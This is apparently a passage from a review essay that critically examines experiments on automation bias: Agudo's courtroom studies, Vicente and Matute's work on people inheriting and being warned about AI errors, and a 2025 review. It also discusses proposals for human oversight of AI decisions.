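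In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction and then predicted again. They rarely changed their predictions. Agudo and colleagues suggest this was because participants knew that the program was right only 68% of the time and because they had judged first. Agudo and colleagues' own results weaken the second explanation, because compliance was low whether participants judged before or after seeing the computer's assessment.

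### Which form of automation bias?

Compliance was much higher in studies where people had to look up the evidence against the machine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe drugs with a simulated computer system. The researchers told the students always to check alerts against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. The students wrongly withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert. Agudo and colleagues report this as an increase of 56.9%, but the increase was 56.9 percentage points, which made the error nearly nine times as common.

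*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* uses the prescribing study as its example of weak automation bias, in which people follow an aid without checking its advice against the evidence. Skitka's students may have shown the same bias. Agudo's participants had nothing to look up, because they had read the testimonies before the AI's assessment appeared. Anyone who then followed the assessment did so despite knowing the evidence against it, which is the strong form. Some participants may have skimmed the testimonies, but the design gave them little reason to rely on the AI to save effort.

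The article's example of the strong form is a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 estimates made with an AI's help (7%), the experts abandoned their own correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. The nearest equivalent in Agudo's first experiment is the ten out of 74 judgment-first participants who complied. Ten is an upper limit, because some of them may have held the wrong verdict before they saw the AI's.

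The courtroom experiments show that a wrong AI assessment makes people's verdicts less accurate, but they show little automation bias in the sense of people adopting the AI's error as their own. Agudo and colleagues say they found no excessive compliance, and suggest that participants noticed the contradiction between the AI and the testimonies. The experiments did not test for weak automation bias, such as when an official confirms a rating without reading the file.

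Several features of the design probably kept compliance low. The researchers chose easy cases because errors there would be clear evidence of a serious problem, and they acknowledge that more ambiguous testimonies might have raised compliance. That choice makes sense for studying harm, but it makes the compliance rate a poor guide to difficult decisions. Only 12 of the 150 people in the first experiment had worked or studied in the field of justice. The researchers cite a later study by Green and Chen to claim that lay people and professionals behave alike, but participants in an online experiment do not have an official's caseload or need a colleague's approval to change a rating.

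### Agudo's conclusions on human oversight

The article recommends that people judge first and that the AI then give a second opinion, warning them of possible errors. Because a wrong second opinion can still lead someone to abandon a correct verdict, Agudo and colleagues add a third party, an outside auditor or a committee, to examine disagreements and make the final decision. They did not test this arrangement, but their judgment-first condition resembles its first two stages, and the AI's error did mislead people in this way there. Whether a committee would correct the resulting verdicts depends on how well its members resist the same AI assessment, which they would also have seen.

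The researchers also want audits to examine both how well a system's algorithm predicts and how officials use the system. They say supervisors should know a system's error rate and have the time, skills and incentives to disagree with it. This is sensible advice, but neither experiment varied any of these factors.

Agudo Díaz and Liberal (2024), in *El algoritmo paternalista*, take a broader and more political view. They call an algorithm "paternalistic" when it takes over people's decisions on the assumption that people decide badly. Their examples range from Netflix's filtering of its catalogue to fully automatic decisions, with RisCanvi in between. They argue that having officials only confirm or modify a rating treats the officials' own judgment as unnecessary. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge to discuss systems that call on a person only when something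 goes wrong, such as automated passport gates. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then rely on a person who has been passively watching to take over in an emergency. Agudo Díaz and Liberal add that this person can be blamed for an error whether or not they intervened.

The book is less careful with the evidence than the article. It reports that wrong assessments reduced accuracy but leaves out the low compliance. It says that nobody had publicly questioned RisCanvi since 2009, although El País (2021) had reported that experts were divided over using an automated system for such decisions. It also says that no external audit of RisCanvi existed, but the data company Dribia had audited the algorithm in *Informe Tiresias* (2024), dated ten months before the book came out. The audit examined RisCanvi's estimates of five risks, including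 violent reoffending, and proposed changes to the algorithm and its transparency. By February 2025 the Catalan government was planning to update the algorithm that year, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

Agudo Díaz and Liberal welcome automation for dirty, dull and dangerous work but want a public debate before governments use it to estimate someone's guilt or risk of reoffending, or to decide how to protect a victim of violence. They also write that it is still unclear how people and AI should work together to keep an algorithm's errors out of the final decision, which is the narrower question the experiments raised.

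## How have other researchers used and extended Agudo's findings?

Agudo's experiments measured what people decide while an algorithm is advising them or just afterwards on the same case. They don't show whether people keep making an AI's errors in new cases after it stops advising them. Vicente and Matute (2023) studied that question in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Helena Matute is Agudo's former supervisor and co-author, and Lucía Vicente worked in the same department at Deusto.

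### Errors that outlast the AI

Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. Half learned that a sample with mostly dark cells was positive, and the other half learned the reverse. After some practice, one group saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The label was wrong for the ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right for the other 50.

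In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it (d = 0.59). Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples, so the task was easy and the wrong labels misled people.

The second experiment, with 199 people from Prolific, added a phase in which everyone classified 25 more samples alone. The AI group misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong 35% of the time with the AI and 18% of the time without it. The other group's rates were 6% and 5%. The new phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for the others (d = 0.37).

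Vicente and Matute call this inheriting the AI's bias. They also considered whether people who had relied on the AI simply needed time to return to judging for themselves. The evenly split samples are evidence against that, because slow readjustment would not by itself push people toward the AI's side. They also write that biased recommendations can affect behaviour "in the long term", but the experiments cannot show this, because the second phase came straight after the first and nobody was tested days or weeks later.

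The third experiment is closest to Agudo's work on the order of advice. Its 197 participants each classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without. Working alone first did not protect people, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who began alone made errors on 7% of the critical samples, and their error rate rose to 37% when they began using the AI, the same rate as for people who had the AI from the start.

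Those who started with the AI still made errors on 33% of the critical samples after losing it. The article reports no significant drop in errors when the AI was switched off (p = .085), but that p-value is corrected for many comparisons, as in Agudo's dating results. Without the correction, the t-value of 2.86 would normally give a p-value of about .005. Errors probably did fall a little, but they stayed far above the 7% rate among people who had not yet used the AI.

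This result does not rule out Agudo's judgment-first arrangement, in which participants committed to a verdict on each case before they saw the AI's assessment. Vicente and Matute's participants had practised without an AI, but they then saw each new sample and its label together. Such practice seems to be a poor substitute for judging each case first, and Agudo found that even judging first did not fully protect people.

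People followed the wrong advice more often here than in Agudo's courtroom experiments. This may be partly because people had to classify each tissue sample as positive or negative, with no equivalent of "medium". The coloured label was also easier to take in than a grid of 2,500 cells, so some people may have stopped looking closely at the samples. In the third experiment, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, but this doesn't show whether they noticed the mistakes on the samples they got wrong.

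Participants' ratings of the AI are hard to interpret too. In the first two experiments, people who made more errors also rated the AI as more accurate (correlations of 0.56 and 0.61), much as Skitka's students did with their monitor. In the third, the correlation was 0.06. Participants gave these ratings at the end, so they may have followed the AI because they trusted it, or rated it highly because they had followed it.

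### Do warnings help?

Agudo and colleagues recommended that supervisors know a system's error rate, but they did not test whether knowing it helps. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the same tissue task. In their first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. The second and third experiments replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included people who read the warning but did the task without the AI.

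The table gives the error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups of nearly equal size.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors in the first phase (with the AI, except in the last row) | Errors in the second phase (alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
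| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group told nothing, though only in the second half of the AI phase (p = .022), while the "80% correct" group did not (p = .262). This does not show that one message worked better than the other, and when the researchers compared the two directly, they found practically no evidence of a difference (p = .997, or about .42 without the correction for multiple comparisons).

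Either message may have helped somewhat. Without the correction, the p-value for the difference between the "80% correct" group and the uninformed group would be about .015. In earlier experiments described by Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song also found that people accepted an AI's suggestions less when they knew how accurate it was, whether the figure was given as successes or failures.

Knowing the error rate was not enough to prevent mistakes. At the end of the first experiment, people who had been told nothing estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either informed group, yet they had made the most errors. They may have worked out the rate only gradually, or known that the AI was sometimes wrong but not when, since an overall error rate doesn't show which recommendations to reject.

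The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment (p = .005), both while participants were using the AI and afterwards. In the third experiment, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the critical samples, eight times the rate of people working alone. The researchers acknowledge that a simple message may not be enough.

They are more positive about the results after the AI was switched off in the third experiment. Unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned people did not (p = .485), so they concluded that the warning reduced the inherited bias. But the t-value for the warned group was 2.08, which would give a p-value of about .04 without the correction, so the warning probably left some of the bias in place. The difference between warned and unwarned people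 was not significant either, though its p-value would have been close to .05 without the correction. The best evidence that warnings help is that people who read about the AI's errors did better afterwards in all three experiments, by 9 to 14 percentage points.

The warnings had no detectable effect on how people classified the evenly split samples. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 66% for unwarned people (p = .276).

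Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to real systems. In the second and third experiments, everyone who used the AI first read that such systems can help to reduce human error. The unwarned group read only this praise, which may have increased its reliance on the AI. The task was also so easy that rejecting good advice did little harm, because participants could usually find the right answer themselves. A warning might do harm where the AI is better than the person, and Vicente and Matute cite a study in which an explicit warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

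### What the citations claim

Vicente and Matute draw on Agudo's work mainly for background. Their experiments use a different task and different measures, so they are not replications of hers. The 2023 article cites the voting and dating study as one of several suggesting that over-reliance on AI depends on the context and the task. That study supports the idea that an algorithm's influence varies with context, though the difference was one of degree. It did not measure over-reliance, because no candidate or date was a wrong choice.

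The 2026 article goes further, citing the same study, along with Logg and colleagues, for the claim that people "tend to over-rely" on AI advice. Neither study measured whether people relied on an algorithm too much. Matute is an author of both the 2021 study and the article that overstates its findings.

Vicente and Matute use the courtroom study more accurately, citing it as evidence that wrong suggestions lead people into mistakes even when they could have decided better alone. Some of Agudo's participants who judged the case before seeing the suggestion did give up accurate verdicts, so the claim holds whether or not the result is called automation bias.

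Romeo and Conti (2025), two researchers at the University of Catania, also include the courtroom study in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, their review of 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025. They report that Agudo's AI-first participants were "significantly more likely to align with incorrect AI assessments". This is true of participants' own verdicts, but the significant difference was between people who had already seen the incorrect assessment and people who had not yet seen any. It therefore doesn't show that order matters when both groups have seen the assessment.

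The review later cites the finding as evidence that AI-first procedures "may increase user compliance", but Agudo and colleagues found no significant increase in compliance. According to the review, researchers most often measure automation bias as agreement with incorrect recommendations, and the courtroom study found little automation bias on that measure.

Romeo and Conti also discuss three studies that question automation bias, including one with 124 police officers and one with 114 mental health practitioners. These studies found that people mainly accepted advice that matched what they already thought. Agudo's low compliance rates would have been relevant to that discussion, although she did not test whether participants preferred advice that confirmed their views.

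The review also lists her sample sizes as 80 and 160 participants, when they were 150 and 260. Its total of 19,774 participants across the 35 studies is therefore 170 too low. The error barely affects that total, which includes 9,000 participants from one study of aircraft identification, but it makes Agudo's experiments look little more than half their real size.

A single scale from aversion to over-reliance can mislead, as one study in Romeo and Conti's review shows. Gaube and colleagues gave diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. According to the review, the radiologists rated advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI but relied on it anyway, so their ratings would count as aversion and their decisions as reliance. Agudo's voters could likewise follow a badge without any special trust in the algorithm behind it. Romeo and Conti nevertheless describe over-reliance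 and under-reliance as opposite forms of badly calibrated trust.

### A second opinion for human overseers

On policy, Romeo and Conti draw most directly on Agudo's proposal that people decide first and use AI as a second opinion. They present it as an alternative to laws that treat human oversight as a general remedy, and suggest that it may reduce over-reliance while preserving people's autonomy. They leave out the outside auditor or committee that Agudo and colleagues wanted for settling disagreements, which makes the proposal look safer than the experiments suggest.

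The other evidence in the review is also mixed. Cabitza and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, comparing AI advice shown before the doctors made their own judgment with advice shown after. Showing the advice first improved diagnostic accuracy overall but made wrong advice more influential. When doctors judged first, some stuck to their initial view, while others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them. An agency choosing between the two orders would need to know how often its system is wrong and which kind of mistake would be most serious.

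Vicente and Matute explain that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their outputs and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much. An on-screen warning is an easy way to remind overseers of that tendency, but the third tissue experiment suggests that they could read it and still approve many of the AI's errors.

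The courtroom study has drawn interest outside Europe. Peru's Congress has a Spanish translation of the 2024 article on its website, though that does not show that legislators have acted on it.
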